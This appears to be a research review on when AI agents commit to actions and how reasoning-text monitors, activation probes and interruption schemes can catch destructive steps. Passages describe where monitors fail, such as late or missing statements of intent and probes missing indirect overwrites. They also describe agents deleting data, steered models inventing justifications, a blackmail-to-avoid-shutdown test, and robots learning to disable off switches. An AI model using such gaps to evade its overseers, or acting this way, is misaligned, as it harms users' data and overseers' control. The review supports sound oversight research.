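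When the model's preference changed, the accuracy of its answers about its surroundings almost never did. For 46 of the decisions, the researchers also asked the model six factual questions at each point, such as whether a neighbouring cell was a wall. The leading move changed 682 times, but the correctness of any answer changed in only 14 of those cases. In 161 of the 682 changes, a worse move replaced a good one, and in 66 of these all six answers stayed correct. An import agent could likewise report accurately that the data file has no backup while its preference shifts from copying to deleting, so asking it about the file would not reveal the shift.

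### Settled and still changeable

The inserted sentence that usually changed the forced choice in the grid world claimed that a second look showed the runner-up to be the correct move. How often it worked for Okcu and colleagues depended on the model's confidence:

| Probability of the eventual move before the insertion | Forced choice switched to the inserted move |
|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | 100% |
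| 0.70 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
| 0.95 or above | 62.5% |

A neutral sentence of similar form that named no move changed the choice in only 9.6 percent of cases, so a sentence's effect came mostly from its content. Higher confidence made the choice harder to change, but it could still be changed at every confidence level.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants to intervene late, but with some reservations. The researchers measured the choice immediately after the inserted sentence. If the model had kept reasoning, it might have checked the claim against the grid and returned to its first choice. The sentence also appeared in the model's reasoning as if the model had written it, but a developer's message would not appear that way. Because one sentence can change a settled choice, a mistaken sentence can also make that choice worse.

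The wording of an intervention seems to matter a great deal. In another test, the team paired the grid from one decision with reasoning from a different one. The forced choice mostly followed the borrowed reasoning. The move that matched that reasoning had an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the move that matched the actual grid. Telling the model to disregard the mismatched reasoning changed the choice in 5.8 percent of cases and produced the intended move in 1.0 percent. If this carries over to other agents, telling the import agent "the correct step is to work on a copy" would have a much better chance of stopping it than "ignore your earlier note about removing rows".

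Editing the activations was far less effective than editing the text. Okcu and colleagues added a direction associated with a particular move to the activations over the last dozen tokens of reasoning. This produced the intended move in 3.6 percent of cases, exactly as often as a random direction of the same size. Replacing the entire internal state over those tokens with the state from another decision produced that decision's move in 20.8 percent of cases. They tested only certain layers and edits, and a better-chosen edit might succeed. For now, an outsider who wants to change this agent's choice can do so reliably only by editing the text.

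### Late settling in addition

In a third result, the model commits to an answer near the end of its reasoning. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* tested Olmo-3-7B, a small open model, at three successive stages of its training. Each version wrote out its steps as it added four-digit and six-digit numbers. For 77 problems on which all three versions had produced a usable trace, the study gave every trace to each version and forced it to answer at the natural breaks between steps.

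Halfway through the reasoning trace, at most 18.8 percent of the runs in any pairing of writer and reader had settled on the correct answer for good. At 80 percent of the trace, the highest share for any pairing was 44.4 percent. By the end, the share ranged from 40.0 to 84.4 percent across pairings.

The models often lost an early correct answer and regained it only near the end, probably because written addition fills the trace with partial results. If a model has just written that the ones column sums to 14 and carried the 1, it may output an intermediate number when forced to answer immediately. The models may therefore appear to settle late partly because they were interrupted, and resampling the rest of the reasoning from the same points could show a far more stable outcome.

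The figures are also low because this study counts only correct answers as commitment, so it is weak evidence that preferences form late. It is better evidence that a model may lose an answer it could give at the start, at least for a while, as it reasons.

### Why the results disagree

| Study | Model and task | What counts as settled | Position in the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalena and colleagues | gemma-4-26B, mathematics, logic and science | Largest rise in confidence | 13–23% |
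| Scalena and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b, same tasks | Largest rise in confidence | 43–68% |
| Okcu and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b, grid world | Last change of the leading move | Median 49% |
| Okcu and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b, grid world | Eventual move above 0.8 for good | Median 65% |
| *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* | Olmo-3-7B, addition | Every later forced answer correct | At most 19% of runs by halfway |

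One team found a jump and another found a gradual sharpening. Both results come from gpt-oss-20b, so model family cannot explain the difference. The teams roughly agree on where in the trace the change happens, and what each team computed explains much of their disagreement about its shape.

Okcu and colleagues base their description largely on averages over many decisions. If every decision jumped from 0.35 to 0.92 in a single step, and the jumps were spread evenly over the trace, the average would still climb in a straight line. Ruling this out would require the ratio of the largest to the second-largest rise within each decision, which they do not report. Their count of six changes of lead does show that most decisions had several turning points. But the leading answer in the mathematics traces also changed repeatedly before the jump. The lead can pass between weakly preferred options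 until the preference for one of them suddenly rises.

The task probably contributes as well. A mathematics problem has one right answer, but two moves in a grid can lie on equally short routes to the goal. The model's preference can then switch back and forth between them without consequence, which adds to the count of changes.

The choice of which traces to analyze has a large effect on how sharp the rise in probability looks. Okcu and colleagues kept all 1,276 decisions. If they had kept only those whose probability rose by at least 0.5, they would have excluded the typical decision to move right, which started at 0.66 and could rise by at most 0.34. The remaining decisions would be those in which reasoning had to overcome a low starting probability, and their rise might well look sharper.

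Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, attribute much of the variation in when a model settles on an answer to the difficulty of the question. They studied DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and gpt-oss-120b on two sets of multiple-choice questions. On MMLU-Redux, a collection of exam questions that mostly test recall, forced answers and probes both predicted the model's final answer well from the start of the reasoning. On the harder GPQA-Diamond, both measures started near chance and improved gradually. Difficulty also depends on the model. Smaller models derived from DeepSeek-R1 needed more reasoning on MMLU-Redux before they settled. For the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, probe accuracy started near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the trace.

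Scalena and colleagues disagree, reporting that model family matters more than difficulty. Both claims may be right, because their filter removed the questions that a model could answer without reasoning, and those questions account for the early answers on MMLU-Redux. Difficulty may largely determine whether a model still has to settle on an answer once it starts reasoning. If it does, the model family may determine how soon it settles.

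The broadest comparison is by Gonzàlez I Català, Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, who covered sixteen open-weight models and four benchmarks of mathematics and science. Instead of forcing answers, they sampled 16 continuations at every sixteenth token. They counted a trace as committed from the point after which one answer kept at least 80 percent of the continuations. From the variance components they report, one can work out where the differences in timing came from:

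| Source of variation in the commitment point | Share of the variance |
|---|---|
| Traces from the same model on the same benchmark | 64% |
| Particular combinations of model and benchmark | 17% |
| Model | 16% |
| Benchmark | 3% |

Knowing the model and the task is therefore only limited help in predicting when a given trace will settle, and a headline figure such as "49 percent" is a poor guide to any single run. However, the 64 percent mixes differences between questions with chance differences between attempts at the same question, because the study used only one trace per question for each model.

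Sampling noise also pushes the measured commitment point later. If an answer's true probability is 0.9, it will fall short of 80 percent in about 7 percent of samples of 16. Over ten later readings, the chance of at least one such false dip is about even. The timing figures also leave out traces that never settled. Within these limits, Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues found that models tuned to follow instructions committed earlier than their untuned versions, and that a higher sampling temperature delayed commitment. A developer can therefore shift the commitment point unintentionally by changing the sampling temperature.

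The evidence so far supports a real jump for problems that have one answer and that a model cannot solve without reasoning. It is not yet known whether an agent's choice between actions settles as abruptly. Scalena and colleagues did not test agents or tool use, and they note that the boundary may not exist in those settings or may take a different form.

### Confidence that arrives too early

An answer that settles before the reasoning can affect it is a problem for accuracy as well as oversight. In *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) forced answers at eleven evenly spaced points along the reasoning trace and recorded how often they matched the model's final answer. They called the confidence progressive if agreement rose steadily along the trace, and premature if it showed little upward trend, with a rank correlation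 below 0.4. Another language model then searched the traces for logical flaws.

On commonsense questions, prematurely confident traces contained 0.47 flaws on average and progressive ones 0.17. On questions from a law school admission test, the figures were 5.84 and 4.36. On two other benchmarks, the difference was only about a tenth. Prematurely confident traces also had more flaws among correctly answered commonsense questions, so bad reasoning behind wrong answers doesn't fully explain the link.

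Both parts of this measurement are rough. A rank correlation is also low when agreement starts high, collapses and then recovers. The addition traces, where stable commitment came late, were close to this pattern. The flaw labels are debatable. In the main illustration, the model has to choose which idea a man called James would *not* like. It writes that James would probably favour the "control model" and then answers "manual". Gai and colleagues present this answer as contradicting the reasoning, but rejecting an option because James would like it seems consistent.

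They also report something that runs against the pattern in *Reasoning Theater*: after reinforcement learning, which here rewarded a model for correct final answers, harder tasks left it more prematurely confident. Their explanation is that a model rarely produces a good step-by-step solution to a hard problem early in training, so the training has few such traces to reward. The evidence comes from an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For these experiments they used the score

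O = 0.5c₀ + 0.3c₂₀ + 0.1c₄₀ − 0.1c₆₀ − 0.3c₈₀ − 0.5c₁₀₀

where c₂₀, for example, is the share of forced answers that are *correct* after 20 percent of the trace. A strongly negative score means that correct answers appear gradually. After ordinary training the average was −0.276 on easy puzzles and −0.018 on hard ones.

The weights in this formula add up to zero, so any flat series scores zero, whether the model is right from the first token or never right. The model solved only 19.1 percent of the hard puzzles. With so many failures, we would expect a score near zero whether or not the model had committed to an answer early, so the conflict with the finding that easy questions settle sooner is much weaker than it looks. For model size, Gai and colleagues compared forced answers with the model's own final answer, and here the two studies agree that larger models settle earlier.

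The score was more useful as a training signal. Gai and colleagues subtracted it from the reward, so training favoured traces whose forced answers became correct gradually. Accuracy on the hard puzzles rose from 19.1 to 61.1 percent, and the share of traces with at least one flaw fell from 93.5 to 45.5 percent. Part of the accuracy gain came from partial credit for traces that reached the right answer and then lost it. When the team applied the signal only to traces with correct final answers, accuracy still rose by 24 points. Training can therefore change the point at which a model settles, and positions measured on one generation of models may not hold for the next.

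### What a check on the reasoning text can catch

A person or program reading the trace can catch a harmful plan that the model writes down, possibly while the choice is still open. In the grid world, the agent mostly worked out its surroundings in the text up to the commitment point. In the mathematics traces, that text included candidate answers that the model later dropped. The import agent's note about removing malformed rows is this kind of text, and a monitor that flagged it could prompt the developer to step in before the agent writes the command.

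But the text often lags behind the preference. Boppana and colleagues had a second language model read DeepSeek-R1's reasoning as it grew and identify which answer, if any, R1 had reached. On the easy exam questions, this monitor identified the answer much later than forced answers or probes did. One question asked what people meant by the term "New World Order". The probe gave the eventual answer a probability above 90 percent from the start, while R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The monitor's instructions discouraged it from solving the question itself, and it could reply that the text didn't yet indicate an answer, so its lag measures how late the text discloses a choice. A reader who knew the subject might still have predicted the answer from the question alone.

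In the grid world, Okcu and colleagues found an explicit statement of the chosen move in only 59 percent of decisions. These statements came a median of 523 tokens after the forced choice had stopped changing. A monitor waiting for the agent to state its decision would have found no statement in the other 41 percent.

What the agent wrote after settling is easy to mistake for deliberation. The share of sentences that worked out a solution was 25 percent before it settled and 45 percent afterwards, and words associated with checking became almost four times as frequent. Scalena and colleagues found that sentences opening with words such as "wait", "but" or "check" were about as common after the jump in confidence as before it, so a reader can't use them to judge whether the answer is still open.

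Boppana and colleagues compared traces in which the probe's confidence stayed at 90 percent or more throughout with all the others. Backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations appeared in about 2 percent of steps in the confident traces and 4.5 percent in the rest. A trace with many of these passages is therefore more likely to come from a model that was uncertain at some point. But a single passage is poor evidence that the model is uncertain at that moment, because when the researchers looked for a link between these passages and nearby shifts in confidence, the results varied with the model, the benchmark and the size of the window.

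Reasoning after the commitment point can still affect the answer, so a monitor cannot safely skip it. When gpt-oss-20b's reasoning was ended as soon as a probe detected a final answer, accuracy on the logic puzzles fell from 97 to 86 percent, and only 6 percent of the tokens were saved. Tests that remove one statement at a time can also miss a statement's role if another statement makes up for its loss. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, blocking the model's access to the line that used a carried digit did little more damage than blocking a random line. Blocking both that line and the one before it, which had established the carry, reduced the fully trained version's accuracy from 92.9 to 53.6 percent, compared with 78.6 percent for a random pair.

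Training against early confidence may make a model's written reasoning somewhat more informative. When Gai and colleagues added misleading hints to competition problems, the reasoning mentioned the hints in 15.2 percent of cases after ordinary training and 22.2 percent after training against early confidence.

With the import agent, the serious mistake would be to assume that late deliberation means the agent is still undecided. Suppose its eighth sentence had been "Wait, I should consider whether to work on a copy", when the forced probability of deletion was already 0.97. A monitor that believed the sentence would have let the agent continue, expecting it to weigh the options. Two sentences later, the agent would have issued the command to overwrite the file.

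## What activations reveal before an action is written

Coding agents often go straight from one tool result to the next command without writing any reasoning, so a monitor that reads the reasoning trace has nothing to check at those steps. The model still computes the command from its activations, which whoever runs the model can record at every token. If those activations already contain information about the coming action, a probe could warn an overseer before the model writes the command.

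Earlier work on ordinary text made it plausible that activations could reveal an action before it is written. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) cites two examples. Pal and colleagues (2023) found that a single activation vector can hold enough information to predict several later tokens, and Lindsey and colleagues (2025) showed that Anthropic's model Claude plans rhyme words before it completes a line of poetry. The newer experiments test whether activations can also predict an upcoming action.

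### How to train and score a probe

To train a probe, a researcher starts with finished runs. From each one they save the activations at a chosen layer and a chosen token, for example the last token of the prompt. This gives a vector x of several thousand numbers. They label it y = 1 if the model went on to take the action and y = 0 if it did not. Logistic regression then finds weights w and a constant b that bring the prediction

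ŷ = σ(w · x + b), where σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)),

as close as possible to the labels. Finally, the researcher scores runs that played no part in the training.

The usual measure of a probe's success is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a random case in which the model acted than to a random case in which it didn't, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is a perfect ordering. A live monitor also needs a threshold above which it raises an alarm. Its catch rate is the share of harmful actions that score above the threshold, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless ones that do. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, and even a low false-alarm rate can produce many false alarms over a long run.

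These figures all depend on which harmless cases the test includes. A probe could easily distinguish a script that rewrites a data file from a command that prints an error log, just by recognising scripts. The import agent's developer would need a probe that distinguishes a script that rewrites the file from one that only reads it.

Even a probe that predicts an action perfectly may be reading something that plays no part in producing it. Steering tests for this. Esakkiraja and colleagues averaged the activations over cases in which the model called a tool (μ₊) and over cases in which it did not (μ₋), then added the difference to the activations h in new runs:

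v = μ₊ − μ₋

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets how strongly adding v pushes the model toward calling a tool, and a negative α pushes it away. If adding v makes the model call a tool it otherwise wouldn't have called, and adding an unrelated vector of similar size doesn't, then something along v influences the choice.

### Whether the model will call a tool

The simplest thing to predict about an agent's next step is whether it will call a tool. Esakkiraja and colleagues tested this with two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on the benchmarks When2Call and the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). Each test case gives the model a user's request and a list of tools. The model reasons, then either calls a tool or replies in text, for instance because no tool fits the request. The team trained a separate probe at each of nine positions, from just before the first reasoning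 token to just after the last.

Before the model had written any reasoning, the best probes had an AUROC above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.90 in the fourth. The AUROC then fell to its lowest point about 5 percent of the way through the trace and recovered to almost 1.0 by the end. Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that the start of reasoning introduces uncertainty, which would fit the changes of lead in the grid world. Differences between the tokens may also contribute to the drop. The last token before the reasoning is always the same piece of formatting, whereas the token 5 percent of the way in could be any word, and it is harder to pick out one property from such varied text.

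The probe's prediction before the reasoning matched its prediction at the end in over 80 percent of cases. That is much better than always guessing "call", which would be right a little over half the time if the models mostly responded correctly, since a tool call is the right response in about 57 percent of When2Call cases. In the remaining cases, up to a fifth of the total, either the reasoning changed the model's choice or the early prediction was wrong.

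An accurate early prediction from a probe also doesn't prove that the model had already chosen. Suppose a user asks for a song and the only tool is a volume control. Anyone who reads the prompt can tell that the model shouldn't call it, and a probe might succeed just by detecting that the tool doesn't fit the request.

The steering results are better evidence that the direction matters. Depending on the model and benchmark, steering flipped between 7 and 79 percent of choices. At the strongest setting, with 100 test cases in each direction, the results were:

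| Model and benchmark | Calls suppressed | Calls induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call, reasoning off | 18% | 29% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL, reasoning off | 20% | 27% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A direction from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no choices. So the tool-call direction influences what these models do, though on some tasks it left most choices unchanged.

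This is weaker support for an early decision than it looks, because the researchers took the vector from the moment before reasoning but added it while the model read the prompt and again as it wrote. A flip shows that the direction affects the choice at some stage, possibly late in the trace. Adding the vector throughout the trace could also explain why Qwen3-4B flipped more often with reasoning on, since the vector acts on more tokens in a long trace. It may also partly explain why steering worked here but failed in the grid world, where Okcu and colleagues edited only the last dozen tokens of reasoning.

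For anyone who relies on reading traces, the text that followed the steering is more worrying than the flips. One prompt was "play baby Shark", with the volume control as the only tool. Without steering, Qwen3-4B noted that it had no way to play music and declined. With steering, it wrote that the user might want the song, that the available tool was the volume control, and that the correct action was therefore to set the volume to 100. In another case, steering pushed the model away from a tool call. A user wanted a unisex salon in Pleasanton, and the steered model questioned whether the city needed a state, wrote nearly three times as much as it had without steering, and ended by asking for more details.

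Two other language models compared the steered and unsteered responses and sorted the differences into six categories. For Qwen3-4B on When2Call, they agreed on the category in 58 cases where steering had induced a call. In 53 of these, Qwen3-4B had invented facts, default values or user wishes to justify the call. In the other 5, it had acknowledged an obstacle and dismissed it. Because steering induced these calls, the results don't show how often models justify their own early leanings this way. But a trace can evidently give fluent, relevant reasons for a choice that those reasons didn't produce.

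### Information the model does not act on

A probe detects whatever its labels define, which may not be a decision. The labels in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) look similar to those of Esakkiraja and colleagues but mean something different. Sun, Liu and colleagues had each model attempt every task without tools, then labelled the tasks it failed as needing a tool. The tasks ranged from adding small numbers to trillion-scale arithmetic, and from naming the capital of France to answering questions about invented places.

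Across six models, a probe on the activations at the last token of the prompt predicted whether a tool call was necessary, with an AUROC between 0.89 and 0.96. Although their activations held this information, the models called tools far too often. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks, most of which it could have solved without tools.

Sun and colleagues' software reads the probe and then starts the model's response with a short sentence saying either that the model can solve the task directly or that it needs a tool. The model continues the response and can still do otherwise. On average, this cut tool calls by 38 percent and lowered accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. Telling the models in the prompt that tools were expensive cut about as many calls but lowered accuracy by 8.4 points, because the models also skipped calls they needed. The Llama models partly ignored the opening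 sentence, but a stricter version that forced the output format restored control over them.

The title's claim that agents "already know" is somewhat overstated. The prompt shows how large the numbers in a multiplication are, and the probe could learn from 900 labelled examples how large they must be before this particular model fails. The model had no such record of its own failures, so some of the probe's accuracy comes from the labels. For oversight, the gap between the information in the activations and the model's action matters more than whether that information counts as knowledge.

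### A default towards calling, and its suppression

*How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026) looks for the mechanism behind a model's choice of whether to call a tool when reasoning is turned off. In this setting, Qwen3-8B begins its response with either a special token that opens a tool call or ordinary text. The first output token therefore shows whether the model calls a tool, and the relevant activations are those at the last token of the prompt.

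The team built pairs of coding prompts that had the same task and tool but differed in a single verb. They kept 500 pairs in which the model called the tool when asked to "write" the code and replied in text when asked to "discuss" it, and set aside 200 of these for testing. They then ran the "discuss" prompt but replaced its activations at one layer and one token with those from the "write" prompt. In the early layers, the replacement affected the model's response when made at the verb. By layer 24, it had an effect at the last token of the prompt, where copying that one vector made the model call the tool on every test prompt.

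Gong and colleagues average the difference in activations between the two kinds of prompt at that point and call the result the tool-call vector. Adding it to the "discuss" prompts raised the tool-call rate from 0 to 100 percent, and subtracting it from the "write" prompts lowered the rate from 100 to 0. The same direction fully controlled web searches, database queries and emails after the team adjusted its length for each kind of task. A random vector of equal length had no effect in those tasks.

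One might expect "write" to switch tool calling on, but the experiments point the other way. An agent's prompt usually contains a role description, descriptions of the tools, and a template that shows how to format a call. Gong and colleagues removed these parts in turn and measured the probability that the model would open with a call:

| Parts of the prompt present | Neutral request | Request to analyse |
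|---|---|---|
| Role, tool descriptions and format template | 0.85 | 0.004 |
| No format template | Below one in a million | Below one in a million |
| No tool descriptions | 0.95 | 0.41 |
| Format template only | 1.00 | 0.995 |

The format template gives the model a strong default towards calling the tool, but a request to analyse suppresses it when the prompt also contains the tool descriptions. The default applies only when there is a task, since empty turns and unrelated questions produced no calls. Most of the suppression appears in layers 21 to 23. Gong and colleagues approximated the computation there as a sum of many small features. Features more active on requests to analyse contributed about twice as much to the difference between the prompts as features more active on requests to write. Switching off five of the 655,360 features raised the rate of tool calls on the requests to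 analyse from zero to 25.5 percent.

So in these prompts the model would make a call by default, and a request to analyse had to suppress it. Adding a tool-call template to a prompt both changes how readily the agent acts and specifies what format to use.

The vector had a much weaker effect in realistic runs. Gong and colleagues applied it, without adjustment, in the middle of customer-service conversations from a telecom benchmark, with 5,385 to 15,690 tokens of context and 16 to 43 tools. Subtracting the vector suppressed 36.7 percent of the calls the model would have made, and adding it induced calls on 70.0 percent of the turns where the model would have replied in text. A random vector of equal length flipped at most 1.5 percent of decisions.

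Some of this drop comes from how the team chose the matched prompts. They kept only prompts in which changing one word flipped the choice, so the model may always have been close to choosing the other way. In a long conversation, the earlier calls, the tool results and the user's problem can all make another call more likely. Subtracting the vector lowered the score of the tool-call token almost as much in the conversations as in the matched prompts (by 5.55 on average, compared with 7.48), yet nearly two thirds of the calls went ahead. An overseer would mostly want to suppress calls, which the vector did less well than inducing them.

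Even full control over tool calls would not have been enough for the import agent. The agent has to open the error log to diagnose the failure, and opening the log is a tool call, just like overwriting the data file. A vector that blocks both would protect the records but prevent the agent from diagnosing the failure, so a useful monitor has to predict what the call will do.

### Predicting that a command will overwrite a file

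*Reading an impending file overwrite inside GLM-5.3-Flash before the command is written*, by Sarfati at the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a probe for almost exactly the import agent's mistake. GLM-5.3-Flash is an open-weight model with 320 billion parameters, of which 18 billion are active for any one token. It worked as a coding agent on real bug reports, with up to 40 tool calls per episode. Depending on the prompt, its task was either to fix the bug or only to diagnose it, with any change to existing files forbidden. After every call, software compared the files with a snapshot from the start of the episode and counted the call as an overwrite if a file from the snapshot had changed or disappeared.

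In Sarfati's first attempt, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.981, but it mostly detected which tool the agent was about to use, much like the probes for tool calls in general. The agent had two tools, a command line and a file editor. It made 561 of the 579 overwrites with the editor and almost all harmless calls with the command line, so a score based only on the choice of tool reached 0.959.

For the second attempt, Sarfati removed the editor, so the agent had to make every change through the command line. In 300 new episodes it made 7,914 calls, including 546 overwrites. Nine out of ten overwrites used a Python script, but only 12.8 percent of the commands that ran Python overwrote anything, so recognising Python was little help in predicting an overwrite. Sarfati then paired nearly every overwrite with a harmless command of the same kind, from a similar step of another episode and with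 a prompt of similar length. The probe therefore had to distinguish Python scripts that change existing files from those that don't.

This probe reads the activations at the token that opens the tool call, before the model has written the tool's name or any of the command. Sarfati trained it on eight software projects and tested it on four others, where it had an AUROC of 0.986 on 350 matched calls. With a threshold taken from the training projects, where it flagged 90 percent of overwrites, the probe caught 166 of 177 overwrites (93.8 percent) in the new projects and flagged 5 of 175 matched harmless calls (2.9 percent). On the same calls, a probe that could only tell Python from other commands had an AUROC of 0.65, and a score based on the step, the prompt length and the presence of reasoning had an AUROC of 0.58. The first probe, applied unchanged to this harder test, still had an AUROC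 of 0.940, so it had learned something about overwriting.

Although the agent ran at the highest reasoning setting, it left its reasoning block empty before about half of all its calls and before 58 percent of the overwrites. On matched test calls without reasoning, the probe's AUROC was 0.978. On calls with reasoning, Sarfati compared the probe with two monitors that read the text. Claude Sonnet 5, a language model, estimated the chance of an overwrite, and a simple classifier counted words.

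| Monitor, on 156 calls with reasoning | AUROC | Overwrites caught at a false-alarm rate of about 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Activation probe | 0.994 | 96.9% |
| Word counts in the reasoning | 0.893 | 14.1% |
| Language model reading the reasoning | 0.893 | 9.4% |

An AUROC of 0.893 averages over all possible thresholds, so it can be this high even when a monitor that must raise few false alarms would work poorly. A few harmless calls with very high scores are enough to cause this. The language model gave some of its highest scores to calls whose reasoning included a plan for an edit that then failed, or that changed a file elsewhere on the machine.

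The comparison favours the probe, however, because the text monitors saw only the latest block of reasoning. In one episode, the agent had just run a script to patch the source code, but from the wrong directory, so nothing changed. In its next reasoning block, the agent wrote only that it had changed directory by mistake and should rerun the script. The language model put the chance of an overwrite at 20 percent, without seeing the previous command, which showed that the script edits source files. The probe had this information because the activations depend on the whole prefix. The test shows that the latest reasoning is a poor guide to the next command, but a monitor that reads the entire transcript might do considerably better.

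### What the overwrite probe responds to

The errors suggest that the probe responds to the agent's intention to edit an existing file, and only indirectly to whether a file will change. In most of the 11 missed overwrites, the agent changed the file indirectly, by running a script it had saved several turns earlier, starting a program that generates code, or using a version-control command to set its changes aside as part of a test run. Most of the 5 false alarms were attempted edits that failed, for example because the text to be replaced was not in the file.

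The probe also flagged 24 of 40 edits to files that the agent had created earlier in the episode. These edits are labeled harmless because the files aren't in the snapshot from the start of the episode. But an agent that edits its own scratch file is still changing an existing file, and the probe evidently didn't learn to distinguish the agent's files from others. A developer who doesn't mind such edits would have to filter them out another way, such as with a list of the files the agent has created.

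Given this pattern of errors, the probe would probably flag a command from the import agent that opens the data file and writes it back without the malformed rows. But it might well miss a command that runs a cleaning script the agent saved ten steps earlier. The developer would also have trouble judging that command, since it shows only the script's name.

There is also a larger gap between the test and the import case. The import agent's developer had asked for a diagnosis, and in Sarfati's episodes with that instruction, the agent never overwrote an existing file in 2,110 calls with the command line alone or in 2,864 calls in the earlier collection. So the probe caught only overwrites that the agent had permission to make. An agent that overwrites a file against instructions may have much the same activations, since the edit itself is the same. It may also misread the instruction or treat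 the edit as part of the diagnosis, and nobody has measured whether the probe still works in these cases. The diagnosis episodes do provide another estimate of false alarms, since the probe flagged 10 of 600 calls in them, or 1.7 percent.

Sarfati recommends using the probe as a first screen, alongside a safeguard such as a write-protected copy of the project, which would also stop the indirect overwrites.

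### Early for whether, late for what

Esakkiraja and colleagues could predict a tool call from a model's activations before its reasoning began. Sarfati's probe became much less accurate within a sentence. Trained on the token just before the tool call, it had an AUROC of 0.962 one token earlier, 0.919 four tokens earlier and 0.771 sixteen tokens (about a dozen words) earlier.

The two results concern different questions. Whether a request needs a tool depends mostly on the request and the list of tools, and both are in the prompt before the model writes anything. What the tenth or twentieth command will do depends on test results, error messages and half-finished ideas that accumulate during the episode. A coding agent may be almost certain to call some tool next without having settled whether the call will read a file or change one. Sarfati noticed that the score usually rose in the last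 few tokens of the reasoning, as the model settled on a next step, such as giving up on a broken patch and editing the files by hand.

The methods also differ, which exaggerates the contrast. Esakkiraja and colleagues trained a new probe for each position. Sarfati trained one for the end of the reasoning and applied it to earlier tokens. A probe can fail at a new position because the network encodes the same information differently there, so 0.771 is a lower limit for a probe trained specifically for that distance. It also comes from a small sample. Of the 100 calls that Sarfati traced token by token, 60 had no reasoning, and only some of the other 40 had enough to go back sixteen tokens.

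The practical place to check for a destructive command is therefore the token that opens the call. At that point, the coming overwrite can be read from the activations and the file is still intact, which meets two of the three tests for a checkpoint. The third is whether intervening there changes what the agent does. The harness can stop the model at that token, but Sarfati did not test what the agent would do next.

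The probe's warning gives software time to react, but not a person. In one overwrite that Sarfati shows token by token, the whole response is 56 tokens long. The probe also gives only a score, without the name of the file. A harness that waits for the complete command can show the developer the exact command and hold it for as long as they need. A classifier that read the finished command had an AUROC of 0.966 on the matched calls, close to the probe's 0.986, and Sarfati points out that the classifier was trained on only 738 commands.

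The forum post *Rogue AI agents: is surface level monitoring enough* raises the general problem that finding something readable inside a model doesn't establish a safety benefit over simpler methods that look at behaviour. Here the probe's clearest advantage is over monitors that read the model's reasoning, because the probe also works when there is no reasoning to read. Its advantage over inspecting the command is much smaller.

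### Activation monitors in production

Developers already use activation monitors on real traffic. According to the same post, OpenAI runs classifiers on the model's activations at every sampled token and passes worrying signals on for closer investigation. This is feasible because such monitors need little extra computation. A linear probe adds little more than a weighted sum to the work the network already does. By contrast, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on defences against prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, cites an earlier system by Sharma and colleagues that increased computation by 23 percent and refused 0.38 percent of production traffic. Both the added computation and the refusals limited how widely its developers could use it.

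A probe of this kind detects only the property its training examples were labeled for, so someone must think of the danger beforehand. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes a more open-ended method developed by Anthropic. One network turns an activation vector into a passage of English, and a second rebuilds the vector from that passage. Both are trained so that the rebuilt vector closely matches the original. Anthropic applied the method to Claude Opus 4.6 in a test scenario where the model could blackmail an engineer who planned to shut it down. The model refused and wrote nothing about a test, but the passages generated from its activations included the phrase "safety evaluation context".

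Such passages can mislead a human reader even when the second network can rebuild the vector from them, which is what the training rewards. In Jo's experiment with an activation oracle, rewording the question turned mostly correct readings into mostly wrong ones.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why Anthropic is putting more effort into these methods. The company's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, monitors that read text will miss more. Anthropic already runs monitors in production that build on translating activations into text, but Lindsey's team considers them too unreliable, for now, to be the primary line of defence.

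Most developers who build agents on closed models can't add their own probes, because the provider doesn't give them access to the activations. If the import agent ran on such a model, its developer would depend on whatever monitoring the provider had chosen to do. That monitoring might well cover cyberattacks and attempts to evade oversight, but probably not a script that loses 212 customer records while tidying up a data file.

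## Game and robot policies that act without words

Policies that play games or move robots usually don't write out reasoning or commands, so an overseer has no text to inspect. However, the theory of reinforcement learning, which trains agents by reward, divides time into steps, and each step is a checkpoint where an overseer can intervene.

### Interruption at every step

In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) studied how human interruptions affect what an agent learns. In their example, a warehouse robot earns a reward of 1 for carrying a box in from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts down the robot and carries it inside. This reduces the average reward for a trip outside to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers wanted the boxes brought in. By the same logic, a robot that could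 reach its off switch might learn to disable it.

Their remedy treats an interruption as a temporary change of policy. At each step, after history h, the agent chooses action a with probability

θ_t · I(h) · π_INT(a | h) + (1 − θ_t · I(h)) · π(a | h)

Here π is the agent's own policy and π_INT is the policy it follows during an interruption, such as stopping or backing away from a cliff edge. I(h) is high when something in the history h is a reason to interrupt the agent, such as an operator pressing a button, and θ_t limits how reliably the button works. An agent is safely interruptible if it still learns to act as though nobody will interrupt it again.

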